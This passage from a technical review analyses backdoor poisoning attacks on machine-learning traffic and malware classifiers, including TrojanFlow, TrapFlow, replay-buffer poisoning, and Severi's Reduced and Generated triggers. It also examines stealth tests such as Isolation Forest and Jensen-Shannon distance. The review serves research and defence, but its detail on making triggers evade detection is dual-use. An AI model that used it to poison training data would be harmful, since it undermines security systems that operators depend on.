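|---|---|---|
| Modbus flooding (an industrial protocol) | 0.98 | 60% |
| ICMP flooding | 0.97 | 35% |
| Man in the middle | 0.78 | 40% |
| Wiretapping | 0.95 | 35% |
| Fuzzing | 0.92 | 15% |
| Mirai botnet | 0.39 | 80% |

Chathoth and Lee conclude that their attack needs far less data than label flipping. It probably does, but the table isn't a fair test. The last column shows how much data is needed for complete success, while the middle column stops at 2% and includes success rates from 0.39 to 0.98. Without a trigger, the label flipper also has to make the detector miss the whole class of attack, so the false labels must outweigh the true ones throughout that class. The backdoor attacker only has to change the detector's output in the small region where the trigger puts its points. A fairer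 comparison would add the same bursts to malicious traffic, relabel it, and measure how many points each version needs to reach the same success rate.

The attack's one clear failure was on the Mirai dataset. Chathoth and Lee suspect that the dataset is too small and spread over too many devices, so each device contributes few packets to poison. Using traffic from all the devices helped, as did shortening the gaps between the added packets to as little as a tenth of their original length. Longer bursts made the attack more successful across the datasets. The share of poisoned data had a limited effect, and only above a certain threshold.

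The attack worked on several feature subsets, and best on those related to packet size. It also worked on deeper networks and on convolutional ones. All the targets were neural networks, so it is unknown whether the attack works on boosted trees.

The reported success rate counts all triggered samples, and there is no test of triggered attacks on a clean model. Because the bursts directly change the detector's running averages, the rate may include some samples that would evade even a clean model.

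Producing the trigger would also be harder for malware on a real network than the experiments suggest. Chathoth and Lee edit recorded traffic, and when a conversation runs both ways, they insert the replies too. Malware would have to get those replies from a real machine.

The detector for several attack types had over three million packets to learn from, so poisoning 2% of its training set means poisoning more than 50,000 packets. By comparison, 1% of the CTU-13 training set is probably about 1,300 data points.

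To see whether a defender could find the backdoor, Chathoth and Lee used *activation clustering*. The defender takes inputs that the model classifies as benign, records the values in its last hidden layer, and sorts them into groups. If the model reaches the benign verdict by one route for real benign traffic and by another for triggered attacks, two groups should appear. They measured the grouping with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

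$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated. The average score was 0.62 for two groups, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four. In the two-group split, the triggered attacks were spread over both groups.

They take this as evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, but it shows only that splitting the data into two groups fails. Benign traffic from nine different devices may well form several groups of its own, so there was little reason to expect exactly two. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues sorted poisoned CTU-13 data into about 700 groups, and the poisoned points ended up in a group of their own. They grouped the data by feature values rather than hidden-layer values, but their result suggests trying many more groups before concluding that the trigger can't be detected.

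### An attacker who trains the model

An attacker who also trains the classifier needs only a tiny trigger. *TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) assumes that the victim downloads a finished model or rents a training service. One of its targets is a classifier that identifies the application from the sizes of 256 consecutive packets.

Their attacker trains a second network, the trigger generator, alongside the classifier. It looks at the packet sizes in the current and preceding stretches of traffic and decides how many bytes of padding to add to each packet. Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns from clean traffic with true labels and from padded traffic with the target label, which replaces the true label for about 20% of the data from other classes. The generator then learns to minimise

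$$L_G = L_{CE} + \lambda L_2(m),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the classifier's error, $m$ is the list of added bytes, $L_2$ measures its size, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the padding counts. Each network adapts to the other, so the classifier becomes sensitive to exactly the padding that the generator produces.

On traffic from ten applications in ISCXVPN2016 (ISCX 2016), the attack succeeded on 99.6% of samples against a convolutional network and 99.8% against a recurrent one. In the example Ning and colleagues show, no packet grew by more than one byte. They also tested fixed triggers. A wave-shaped pattern of padding increased the traffic by 40.6% and succeeded 62.1% of the time against the convolutional network. A block of maximum-size packets succeeded only 12.2% of the time, partly because the classifier may sample a stretch of traffic that doesn't contain the block.

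For the classifiers that read packet sizes, the published success rates in a separate task, recognising VPN traffic, are identical to the decimal for all three attacks. This looks like a copying error, but the first set of results does not depend on the VPN results.

A clean-label attacker can't use this method. One extra byte per packet would barely change the main study's features, where 256 such packets add at most 256 to a sum of bytes. The extra byte works on packet sizes only because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it. Because the attacker does the training, the operator never sees the training data and can't clean it. Ning and colleagues report that five backdoor detectors missed the attack. Those detectors look for one pattern that works on many inputs, but the generator makes a different pattern for each input.

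*Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers* (Holodnak, Brown and colleagues, 2022) also uses padding as its trigger. Padding is a natural choice for encrypted traffic because encryption hides a packet's content but not its size. Two of the paper's authors later worked on the main study. Severi and colleagues class the attack as packet-level poisoning. Chathoth and Lee describe the paper's attacker as having access to both the traffic and the feature extractor, which is more than their own attacker has.

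### A backdoor planted in self-defence

In website fingerprinting, the classifier belongs to the attacker, an eavesdropper near the user. The Tor network hides which websites its users visit by passing encrypted traffic through several relays, but the eavesdropper can still record the pattern of packets and compare it with patterns from known pages. To train the classifier, the eavesdropper loads many pages through Tor and labels each recording with the page it came from.

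*TrapFlow* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) poisons that training set by inserting bursts of dummy packets into the traffic of one target page at the exit relay, the last relay before the website. An eavesdropper who records this traffic gives it the correct label, and the classifier trained on it learns to associate the bursts with the target page. Adding the bursts to other pages' traffic then makes the classifier mistake those pages for the target.

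Few applications fit the clean-label assumption this well. The eavesdropper records the traffic and has no reason to label one page as another, so the defender doesn't have to get poisoned samples past a labeller. The defender also doesn't need to be subtle. The stronger version inserts 20,000 dummy packets per page load and increases the data sent by about 74%. The operators of a corporate network might notice this extra traffic, but those of a privacy network can choose to accept it.

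With 95 websites, a recent fingerprinting model called RF identified 99.0% of page loads without the defence and 5.8% with it. Inserting 4,000 dummy packets instead lowered RF's accuracy to 16.8% and added about 15% more data. In a test over the real Tor network with 100 websites, RF's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 6.6% and pages took 1.2% longer to load. The amount of extra data in that test is less clear, because the results table gives 103.5% and the accompanying text gives 63.4%.

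These figures measure the eavesdropper's accuracy, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily the target page. The bursts also mislead models that have never trained on them, so the fall from 99% to 6% isn't due only to a backdoor. Liang and colleagues intend the bursts to mislead such models because this protects users before the eavesdropper retrains, though they call that protection relatively limited.

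The best countermeasure found was to retrain the poisoned model briefly on clean recordings equal to 10% of the data. This raised RF's accuracy to 22.1% and the accuracy of another model, DF, from 3.9% to 28.5%. A revised trigger, shaped to resemble the target page's traffic, kept both models' accuracy below 10%.

The main study's entropy ranking needs no access to the victim model, so Liang and colleagues are wrong to dismiss the method as dependent on knowing the model's architecture. Their argument about timing is better. The main study prepares its trigger in advance, but an exit relay has to choose how many packets to insert as the page loads, based only on the traffic so far.

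### A detector that never stops training

Neural networks tend to get worse at detecting old attacks when they train only on new ones. A common remedy is a *replay buffer*, a store of past examples that the operator mixes into every update. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, built a detector with a replay buffer and then poisoned the buffer. The data came from CICIDS2017, a predecessor of CIC IDS 2018, and arrived in four stages, each with new attacks.

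Ariffin and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the buffer, where the attacker changes the timing features of stored examples and sets their labels to benign. They say they follow an earlier clean-label attack, RhythmicFlow, but their own attack is not clean-label in the sense used here, because the attacker sets the labels. The same access also allows a more damaging attack. When Ariffin and colleagues instead gave every stored example a wrong label, the detector's accuracy fell to 0.005.

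The researchers report success rates of 95 to 100% for the backdoor, but three of the nine results in the underlying table are 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible for a share of test points. They calculated the rates by subtracting a clean model's errors from the poisoned model's and dividing by the number of triggers added in that round, rather than counting triggered points directly. With only 20 triggers, ordinary differences between two training runs can be larger than the effect being measured. In other rounds, triggers from an earlier round were still in the test data and were included in the numerator but not the denominator.

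Ariffin and colleagues explain all this and rely on the other six results, but those come from the same formula and could also be wrong, even though they are below 100%. The backdoor probably works, since an attacker who sets the labels can plant one easily. The exact rates deserve little weight, especially as every run used the same random seed.

The claim that the backdoor escapes notice also depends on which metrics the operator monitors. With the smallest buffer, which stores 1% of each class, overall accuracy fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9992. The F1 score averaged equally over all classes fell from 0.996 to 0.968, and to 0.893 with a 10% buffer. An operator who tracks F1 for each type of attack would notice a problem.

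A replay buffer could help a clean-label attacker even if the attacker has no access to it. Suppose malware adds its trigger to 1,000 flows that the operator labels benign, and the buffer keeps a random 5% of each class. About 50 poisoned flows would return in every later update until something displaces them, even if the malware is gone. Nobody has tested whether 50 would be enough to maintain the backdoor, but an operator who discovers an infection should still search the buffer as well as the latest training data.

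### What flawed benchmarks do to the results

All of these experiments use recorded data, mostly from a few popular datasets with known problems:

| Dataset | Backdoor experiments | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | Main study | One bot, recorded in 2011 |
| CIC IDS 2018 | Main study | Simulation artefacts make detection too easy |
| ISCX 2016 | Main study and *TrojanFlow* | Little of the traffic is encrypted |
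| CICIDS2017 | Ariffin and colleagues | Researchers have reported mislabelled flows |

In *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (2025), Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues checked how much of several datasets is encrypted and found that 98.9% of sessions in ISCX 2016 were unencrypted. Their check looked for the main web encryption protocols, so it may have missed sessions encrypted in other ways. Even so, the dataset is very different from today's web. By late 2024, more than 93% of the pages that Chrome loaded were encrypted.

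The readable text in ISCX 2016 hardly affects the main study, which doesn't use packet contents. It matters more for *TrojanFlow*, which also attacks a classifier that takes the bytes inside packets as input. The paper describes those bytes as encrypted, but readable text gives such a classifier much more information than ciphertext would, so its results on ISCX 2016 may not carry over to modern traffic.

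Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested ET-BERT and YaTC, two *pre-trained* traffic models, which learn general patterns from unlabelled traffic and then adapt to a task with a smaller labelled set. With the original data preparation, the two models averaged accuracies of 0.91 and 0.93 on two datasets of modern encrypted traffic. When the researchers replaced addresses, ports, counters and other incidental fields with random values and retrained the models, accuracy fell to 0.59 and 0.68. Given only the encrypted content, ET-BERT scored about 0.12 on ten classes, barely better than guessing. Much of what the models had learned was shortcuts that happened to identify the recording session.

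Shortcuts also arise when one session supplies both training and test data. Ning and colleagues report extracting 200,032 packets and cutting them into 1,000 samples of 256 packets for each of ten applications. Those samples contain 2.56 million packets in total, so the average packet appears in nearly 13 of them. Unless they divided the recordings before cutting them into samples, many test samples overlap with training samples. The reported accuracy on clean traffic would then be too high, and the backdoor's success rate might be as well.

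Wrong labels cause a subtler problem. Ariffin and colleagues' detector has an accuracy of 0.9994 on 227,723 test flows, so its predictions differ from the labels on about 137 of them. If more labels than that are wrong, the detector must be reproducing some of the dataset's mistakes, and a benign label in such data is weak evidence that a flow was benign.

Removing the artefacts from CIC IDS 2018 could raise or lower the main study's success rates, because an easy dataset can make a clean-label backdoor look weaker or stronger than it is. It can look weaker because a shortcut that identifies benign traffic lets the model classify the poisoned points correctly without learning the trigger, as happened with Turner and colleagues' pictures of birds. Malicious traffic that carries the trigger also keeps its own shortcut, which still points to the malicious class. The backdoor can look stronger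 because simulated malware tends to repeat itself, which leaves large parts of feature space empty, with little clean data to counteract the poison. Attacks that change labels should be less sensitive to the artefacts, because a shortcut that points to the true class can't explain a false label, so the model has to use the trigger.

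## Less conspicuous triggers and the tests of their stealth

The Full trigger is a run of copied botnet connections, which anyone who reads the training log closely may recognise. Severi and colleagues therefore designed two other versions to make the poisoning harder to discover. The Reduced trigger uses fewer connections, and the Generated trigger replaces parts of them with values typical of benign traffic. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) describes both in detail, along with two tests of their stealth.

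### The Reduced trigger

To make a Reduced trigger, the attacker first drops every connection that doesn't affect the selected features, such as connections to other ports. The attacker then takes the shortest contiguous run of the remaining connections that still produces the prototype's values on those features.

In the earlier example with 23 log rows, the attacker first removes the four name lookups on port 53. All 19 TCP connections to port 80 have to stay, because the number of TCP connections is one of the selected features. Maxima and minima allow much more trimming than sums and counts. If the attacker had selected only the largest number of packets sent and the shortest duration, and rows four and nine contained those two values, six rows would be enough.

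A trigger with fewer connections takes less work and leaves less to find. But Severi and colleagues note in their conference slides that the poisoned points may still look unlike the rest of the data, since the shortened trigger is still botnet traffic. Trimming might also give an analyst something odd to notice if it removes the name lookup that a computer normally makes before connecting to a new server.

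### The Generated trigger

For the Generated trigger, the attacker keeps the log fields that determine the selected features and fills the other fields with new values that resemble benign traffic. Drawing each value separately would produce impossible records, such as a connection with 9,000 bytes and no packets, so Severi and colleagues use a *Bayesian network* to keep the fields consistent with one another.

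A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows run from some variables, the parents, to other variables that depend on them, without ever forming a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values. If $x_i$ is the value of field $i$ and $P_i$ is the set of its parents, the probability of a whole log row is

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{P_i}).$$

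The graph in this attack has nine fields: the ports at both ends, the service, the protocol, the connection state, and the packets and bytes in each direction. Severi and colleagues chose the arrows between them partly by hand. They measured how closely each pair of fields is related, using correlation and mutual information (how much knowing one field reduces the uncertainty about another), then drew on the strongest relationships and their own knowledge of network traffic. They left out some relationships that would have been complicated to model. Nine fields allow about 1.2 quadrillion graphs without loops, so it would be hard for a program to search for the best one.

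In Severi's example, the most important features have fixed the protocol as TCP and the destination port as 80. The attacker draws the other seven fields from the traffic sample:

| Field | How the attacker draws it |
|---|---|
| Service | From the services seen on port 80, in proportion to how often each occurs |
| Connection state | From the states of TCP connections with that service |
| Sender's port | From the sender's ports seen in connections to port 80 |
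| Packets sent | From a smooth curve fitted to the whole sample |
| Packets received | From a smooth curve fitted to a subset chosen by the number of packets sent |
| Bytes sent | One draw of bytes per packet for each packet sent, all added up |
| Bytes received | One draw of bytes per packet for each packet received, all added up |

Write $s$ for the service, $c$ for the connection state, $o$ for the sender's port, $a$ and $b$ for packets sent and received, and $u$ and $v$ for bytes sent and received. The general formula then becomes

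$$p(s, c, o, a, b, u, v \mid \text{TCP}, 80) = p(s \mid 80)\, p(c \mid \text{TCP}, s)\, p(o \mid 80)\, p(a)\, p(b \mid a)\, p(u \mid a)\, p(v \mid b).$$

Suppose 90% of the connections to port 80 use the ordinary web service, and 70% of TCP connections with that service end normally. A generated row then has both properties with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$.

The smooth curves are *kernel density estimates*. To fit one, the attacker puts a small bell curve on each observed value and averages them:

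$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the observed values, $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $h$ sets its width. If four connections sent 4, 5, 5 and 12 packets and $h$ is 1, the density is 0.26 at 5 packets and 0.002 at 8. A larger $h$ would fill the gap, so the attacker would draw 8 more often even though no observed connection sent that many. (The curve is continuous and can extend below zero, so the attacker also has to round the draws and discard negative ones.)

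A less obvious flaw in the method for drawing bytes is that it makes long generated connections too uniform in size, which a defender could look for. In real traffic, a download consists mostly of large packets and a remote login mostly of small ones. Suppose the average packet size varies between connections with a mean of 200 bytes and a standard deviation of 200. If packet size doesn't depend on a connection's length, real connections with 100 packets carry 20,000 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. Adding up 100 independent draws gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 2,000.

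The generated service and sender's port matter only to a person reading the log, because none of the classifier's 33 features uses them. Three of the features are based on duration, but duration appears in neither the graph nor the list of sampling steps.

### Rows that no network could produce

Severi warns that the method could generate connections that are impossible under TCP, where the two sides have to exchange packets in a certain order. This can happen because no sampling step links the connection state to either packet count. The attacker samples the state based on the protocol and service, and the number of packets received based on the number sent. A row could therefore combine the state S0 (no reply) with 12 packets received, which Zeek would never record.

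Impossible rows could be common. If 20% of the drawn states are S0 and 90% of the drawn packet counts include a reply, 18% of the rows are impossible, and a trigger of ten connections has only a 14% chance of containing none.

Severi suggests two remedies and leaves both to future work. Better generative models might learn the rules of TCP from data, or the attacker could check each generated connection against a formal model of the protocol and reject the impossible ones. After rejection, the remaining connections would no longer follow the sampled distribution, and the trigger might work less well, as most evasion attacks did when Grini and colleagues discarded their invalid points.

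None of this affects an experiment on recorded logs, because the researchers can add any row they like. The success rates for the Generated trigger may therefore be based partly on triggers that an attacker couldn't send.

### Success and size

Severi and colleagues compared the three triggers on CTU-13, with features chosen by information gain:

| Trigger | Success against boosted trees, 0.5% or more poisoned | Success against the neural network | Number of connections |
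|---|---|---|---|
| Full | above 0.8 | about 0.7 | largest |
| Reduced | above 0.8 | about 0.4 | smaller |
| Generated | above 0.8 | above 0.7 | smallest |

The Reduced trigger follows the same trend as the Full one but has a lower average success rate, which fits the general pattern that triggers with more connections work better. The Generated trigger is an exception because it is consistently the smallest but has no loss in success rate. Severi credits the generative model with finding a small set of realistic connections that lead to the prototype.

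The 2024 paper on defences is much less favourable to the Generated trigger. Severi and colleagues report these success rates against boosted trees before any defence:

| Poisoning rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50.7% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| Generated | 29.8% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 62.1% |

These figures average over attacks that chose features with information gain and attacks that used SHAP. This could explain the difference from the earlier result only if the gap between the two rankings were very large. If the information-gain attacks reached 80% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the SHAP attacks must have averaged about 4%. The results for the Full trigger show no sign of such a gap. I would trust the later table more as a guide to what an attacker can expect, because it combines ten runs per figure and doesn't depend on one way of choosing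 features.

The success against the neural network has a different explanation, which turns out to have little to do with poisoning.

### Looking for anomalies

The first test of stealth uses *Isolation Forest*, a standard anomaly detector that relies on unusual points being easy to separate from the rest. It builds many trees. At each step it picks a random feature and a random threshold between the smallest and largest values present, then splits the points there. Splitting stops when each point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

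Take five data points whose largest connections sent 3, 4, 5, 6 and 60 packets. A random threshold between 3 and 60 falls above 6 with probability 54/57, so the first split isolates the last point 95% of the time. The other four points need more splits. The program turns the average number of splits $\bar{h}(x)$ into a score,

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)},$$

where $c(n)$ is the average number of splits expected in a random tree built from $n$ points. For 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A point that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores 0.76.

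Severi reports that the researchers trained the detector on an unpoisoned 10% of the training set, then tested whether it could identify the poisoned points at a poisoning rate of 1%. One measure of its performance is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the score needed for an alarm is lowered. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Features chosen by | Trigger | Precision-recall area | F1 |
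|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Full | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| Information gain | Reduced | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Information gain | Generated | 0.078 | 0.018 |
| SHAP, boosted trees | Full | 0.099 | 0.015 |
| SHAP, boosted trees | Reduced | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| SHAP, boosted trees | Generated | 0.099 | 0.019 |
| SHAP, neural network | Full | 0.061 | 0.015 |
| SHAP, neural network | Reduced | 0.047 | 0.014 |
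| SHAP, neural network | Generated | 0.052 | 0.012 |

Severi concludes that the attacks are "highly inconspicuous in feature space". The detector's scores are low, but they should be compared with chance. A random ranking has an expected precision equal to the poisoned share of the scored data at every threshold, so the area under its precision-recall curve is also that share. If about 1% of the scored points were poisoned, chance is about 0.01, and the detector scored between four and ten times that.

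That could be enough to help an operator. An area of 0.099 means that, averaged over the poisoned points, about one in ten of the points ranked at least as high is poisoned. If the operator inspects ten highly ranked points at that precision, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned point is 65%, against 10% for ten points picked at random. One may be all the operator needs, because the other poisoned points contain the same pattern. But the operator still has to recognise that pattern, and the precision at the very top of the ranking may be better or worse than the average.

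The F1 scores are so low that they mostly reflect a poor choice of threshold. With 1% of the points poisoned, a program that flags every point has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. Its F1 is 0.0198, higher than any of the nine scores in the table. Precision-recall areas of 0.045 and above are possible only if some other threshold gives an F1 above 0.0198.

The Reduced trigger, not the Generated one, was the least conspicuous, with the lowest area in all three comparisons. With information gain, the Generated trigger was easier to flag than the Full trigger, with an area of 0.078 against 0.056. The two tied with SHAP and boosted trees, and the Generated trigger was harder to flag only with SHAP and the neural network. The figures come without standard deviations, so the small differences may be noise, but they don't support the idea that sampling from benign traffic hides the poisoned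 points from this detector.

One possible reason is that the generative model works on single connections, while the detector uses sums, minima and maxima over 30 seconds, so a connection that looks normal can still make a total unusual. The sampled values also do not change the selected features, which take values near the top of the malicious range.

The test favours the defender by providing a clean 10% of the data to train on. A real operator may not have this, because checking security data for tampering takes expensive expert work, as Severi and colleagues argued in 2024. But the test also puts the defender at a disadvantage, because Isolation Forest picks features at random. If the data have 1,152 features, each pick lands on one of the eight selected features less than 1% of the time, unless most of the others are constant. A defender who first narrows the data to a few important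 features, as the 2024 clustering defence does, has a much better chance of seeing the pattern.

### The distance between two logs

The second test compares the connection logs directly, using the *Jensen-Shannon distance* between two probability distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ of one log field, let $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$ be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x Q(x) \log_2 \frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},$$

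and the distance is its square root. With logarithms in base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no value in common.

Suppose 80% of the connections in one log end normally and 20% get no reply, while the shares in another log are 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.0097, so the distance is 0.098.

Severi and colleagues calculated the distance for each log field and averaged over the fields. For reference, the distance between benign connections in the training and test data, which come from different capture periods, was 0.24. At a 1% poisoning rate, all three triggers gave distances well below that. The Generated trigger had the lowest, followed by the Reduced and then the Full trigger.

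The main evidence that the Generated trigger blends in is Severi's comparison of the poisoned training set with the clean one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attacker's connections are mixed with millions of others that appear in both sets, which makes the sets almost identical.

### The dilution limit

Severi and colleagues don't address how large the distance could get if the trigger were as strange as possible, but the answer follows from the definition of the distance.

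Let $e$ be the share of connections in the poisoned training set that the attacker added. For any one log field, let $P$ be its distribution in the clean set and $R$ its distribution among the added connections. In the poisoned set, the field has the distribution

$$Q = (1 - e)P + eR.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex, which means that the divergence from $P$ to a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the divergences from $P$ to its parts. Therefore

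$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) \le (1 - e)\,\text{JSD}(P, P) + e\,\text{JSD}(P, R) \le e.$$

The first term is zero because a distribution has no divergence from itself, and the last step holds because the divergence is at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. The distance is the square root of the divergence, so it is at most $\sqrt{e}$. The same limit applies to the average over all fields.

If 1% of the connections are new, the distance can't exceed 0.1, whatever the trigger contains. That is less than half the reference value of 0.24.

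The true maximum is even lower. If every added connection had values that occur nowhere in the clean log, an exact calculation for $e = 0.01$ gives a distance of 0.071. To reach 0.24, the attacker would have to supply about 11% of all the connections in the training set. Below that share, every trigger passes the test, including one that any analyst would spot at once. (These figures use base 2. Natural logarithms make all the distances smaller by a factor of 0.83, so the attacker would have to add even more connections to reach 0.24.)

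However, a 1% poisoning rate is a share of data points, and the share of new connections can be quite different. The earlier estimates for CTU-13 were about 1,323 poisoned points and six million training connections. If each poisoned point receives the 23 connections from the worked example, the attacker adds about 30,000 connections, or 0.5% of the total, and the distance is at most 0.07. A trigger would need roughly 560 connections per poisoned point before the distance could reach 0.24. The counts are uncertain, but they suggest that only very large triggers could have failed.

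The limit would matter much less if the researchers had compared only the poisoned points with clean ones, as the slides by Severi and colleagues describe. The quiet office computer in the earlier example made 4 connections of its own and 19 for the trigger. The trigger accounts for 83% of the connections in that data point and the limit is 0.91, so a low distance would be evidence that the trigger was well disguised.

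Dilution also makes the order of the three triggers hard to interpret. By the same convexity argument, a trigger with a quarter as many connections has at most about half the distance, even if its connections are no better disguised. The Generated trigger is the smallest and the Full trigger is the largest, so we would expect this order from size alone. To see whether sampling from benign traffic helps, the researchers would have to compare triggers with equal numbers of connections.

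Because the test averages distances over single fields, it also can't detect contradictions between fields, which the Generated trigger risks introducing. Suppose half the connections in a log have the state S0 and no packets received, and the other half ended normally with 10 packets received. Swapping the packet counts between the two halves makes every row impossible, but each field keeps the same distribution, so the average distance is zero.

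Severi and colleagues checked whether poisoning changed the relationships between fields by computing mutual information for pairs of fields in the attacker's clean sample and in the training set poisoned with the Generated trigger. The relationships remained, though their strengths varied. But the check used the whole poisoned training set, so the original traffic could have preserved the relationships even if the added connections didn't follow them.

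A more demanding test would train a classifier to distinguish the added connections alone from matched benign connections, made by similar machines on the same port, using all the fields at once. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the added connections would be well disguised. This test would miss unusual totals over a whole window, so the anomaly detector would still be needed.

### A trigger that works without poisoning

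In the 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues report that the Generated trigger fools the neural network even without poisoning, which they call a strong "adversarial example effect". They leave this pairing of trigger and model out of their tests because their defence works by cleaning the training data, and the effect does not depend on poisoned data.

This means that some, and possibly nearly all, of the Generated trigger's success against the neural network is ordinary evasion. Its success rate of more than 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a small, realistic trigger can plant a backdoor as well as a large one.

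The attack success rate can't separate the two effects, because the clean model that selects the test points sees them *without* the trigger. The missing control is to run the triggered points through the clean model as well. In the notation used earlier, this gives

$$\text{ASR}_0 = \frac{|\{x \in S : f_c(x \oplus T) = t\}|}{|S|},$$

which differs from the ordinary success rate only in using the clean model $f_c$ where the other uses the poisoned model $f_p$.

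Here is what the control might show for 200 triggered test points, with invented numbers:

| | Poisoned model answers benign | Poisoned model answers malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model answers benign** | 124 | 6 |
| **Clean model answers malicious** | 20 | 50 |

The ordinary success rate of 0.72 overstates the backdoor's effect. The poisoned model misses 144 of the 200 triggered points, but the clean model misses 130 of the same points, a rate of 0.65, so poisoning raises the rate by only 0.07. Of the 70 points that the clean model catches, the poisoned model misses 20, or 29%. Some of those 20 misses may come from ordinary variation between training runs, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several clean and poisoned models.

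*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) includes this control in an experiment on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. The researchers trained two networks from different random starting points on clean data. They used one to make triggers and the other to test them, so a trigger couldn't succeed merely by exploiting quirks of the network that produced it. For each kind of trigger, they also poisoned 1% of the data and trained a third network on the poisoned dataset.

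The triggers showed three patterns when tested on a clean network and a poisoned one. A "neutral" trigger, such as the small patch from Gu and colleagues, hardly affected the clean network but fooled the poisoned one. A "positive" trigger often fooled the clean network too, and a "negative" trigger was ineffective against both. The attacker in this experiment changes the labels, but the control of testing triggers on a clean network also applies to clean-label poisoning. Against the neural network, the Generated trigger behaves like a positive trigger. A backdoor in the strict sense needs a trigger that behaves more like the neutral one, since the model should have learned the association from the poisoned data.

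The 2024 traffic paper contains something close to this control for the Full trigger and boosted trees. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Severi and colleagues used a clustering defence that removed all the poisoned points. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified none of the triggered test points, compared with 51% before the defence, so the Full trigger's success against boosted trees seems to come from poisoning. The comparison is imperfect because the defence also removed some clean benign points, which may have made the model more likely to classify traffic as malicious. The paper gives no comparable figure for the Full or Reduced trigger against the neural network, so those success rates could include some evasion.

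The Generated trigger fools a clean neural network, possibly because its sampled fields come from largely benign traffic and make the whole malicious data point look more benign. This is a guess, though *FENCE* evaded a similar classifier by adding only 12 connections. It also doesn't explain how the benign-looking fields outweigh the selected features, which keep their malicious values.

The effect helps an attacker facing a neural network. Evasion normally requires a separate alteration for each data point, but here one pattern works on many. The attacker could skip the poisoning and not have to wait for the operator to collect, label and train on new data, so it would no longer matter how well the trigger is hidden in the training set.

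A trigger that makes malicious traffic look benign complicates research on backdoors. It may also leave benign traffic looking benign, in which case learning the trigger would do little to reduce the training loss. However, if the operator labels new traffic with the existing model, a poisoned training point with such a trigger is more likely to keep its benign label. Running the clean model on both the poisoned training points and the triggered test points would show how much each effect contributes, and it requires no training beyond the clean model already used to calculate the success rate.

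## The trade-off between attack success and detectability

A trigger that makes training points unusual is easy for a model to learn and easy for a defender to find. If 100 poisoned points, labelled benign, share a feature value that no other training point has, that value predicts the benign class perfectly, but anyone who lists the feature's values will find 100 points at a value that should not be there. If 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious points already have the value, the poison raises the count from 20,000 to 20,100, which nobody would notice. But the benign share rises only from 50% to 50.2%, so the model learns almost nothing from the value.

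The best measurements of this trade-off come from studies of malware files, not network traffic. In feature space, malware researchers can set a feature to different exact values and compare the results while keeping everything else the same.

### Rare values and common ones

In their 2020 malware paper, Severi and colleagues designed several *value selectors*, rules for picking a value once the attacker has chosen a feature. Each picks a value that real benign files already have. *MinPopulation* takes the value that the fewest files have. Two others score each value $v$ by the number of files that have it, $c_v$, and by those files' SHAP values for the feature, $\phi(x)$:

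$$\text{CountSHAP}(v) = \frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x \text{ with } v} \phi(x), \qquad \text{CountAbsSHAP}(v) = \frac{1}{c_v} + \sum_{x \text{ with } v} |\phi(x)|.$$

The attacker takes the value with the lowest score. Here are three invented values of one feature:

| Value | Files that have it | SHAP value in each file | CountSHAP | CountAbsSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40,000 | −0.02 | −800 | 800 |
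| 12 | 10 | +0.01 in five, −0.01 in five | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 77 | 1 | +0.30 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

CountSHAP picks 3, a common value that pushes predictions towards benign. MinPopulation picks 77, and CountAbsSHAP picks 12.

Severi and colleagues meant CountAbsSHAP as a compromise between rare and popular values, but the formula strongly favours rare ones. A value that occurs in $c$ files and has an average absolute SHAP value of $s$ scores $1/c + cs$, which is lowest at $c = 1/\sqrt{s}$. For $s = 0.01$, the ideal value occurs in 10 files. A value found in 1,000 files would be ideal only if $s$ were one millionth, which is unlikely for a feature that the attacker picked for its importance.

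The stealthiest method, known in later work as *CombinedSHAP*, chooses features and values together. It takes the feature that pushes predictions most strongly towards benign, gives it the value that CountSHAP selects, and discards every file without that value. It then repeats this on the remaining files until the trigger is large enough. Every step keeps only combinations that occur in real data, so hundreds or thousands of ordinary files can match a trigger of up to 32 features.

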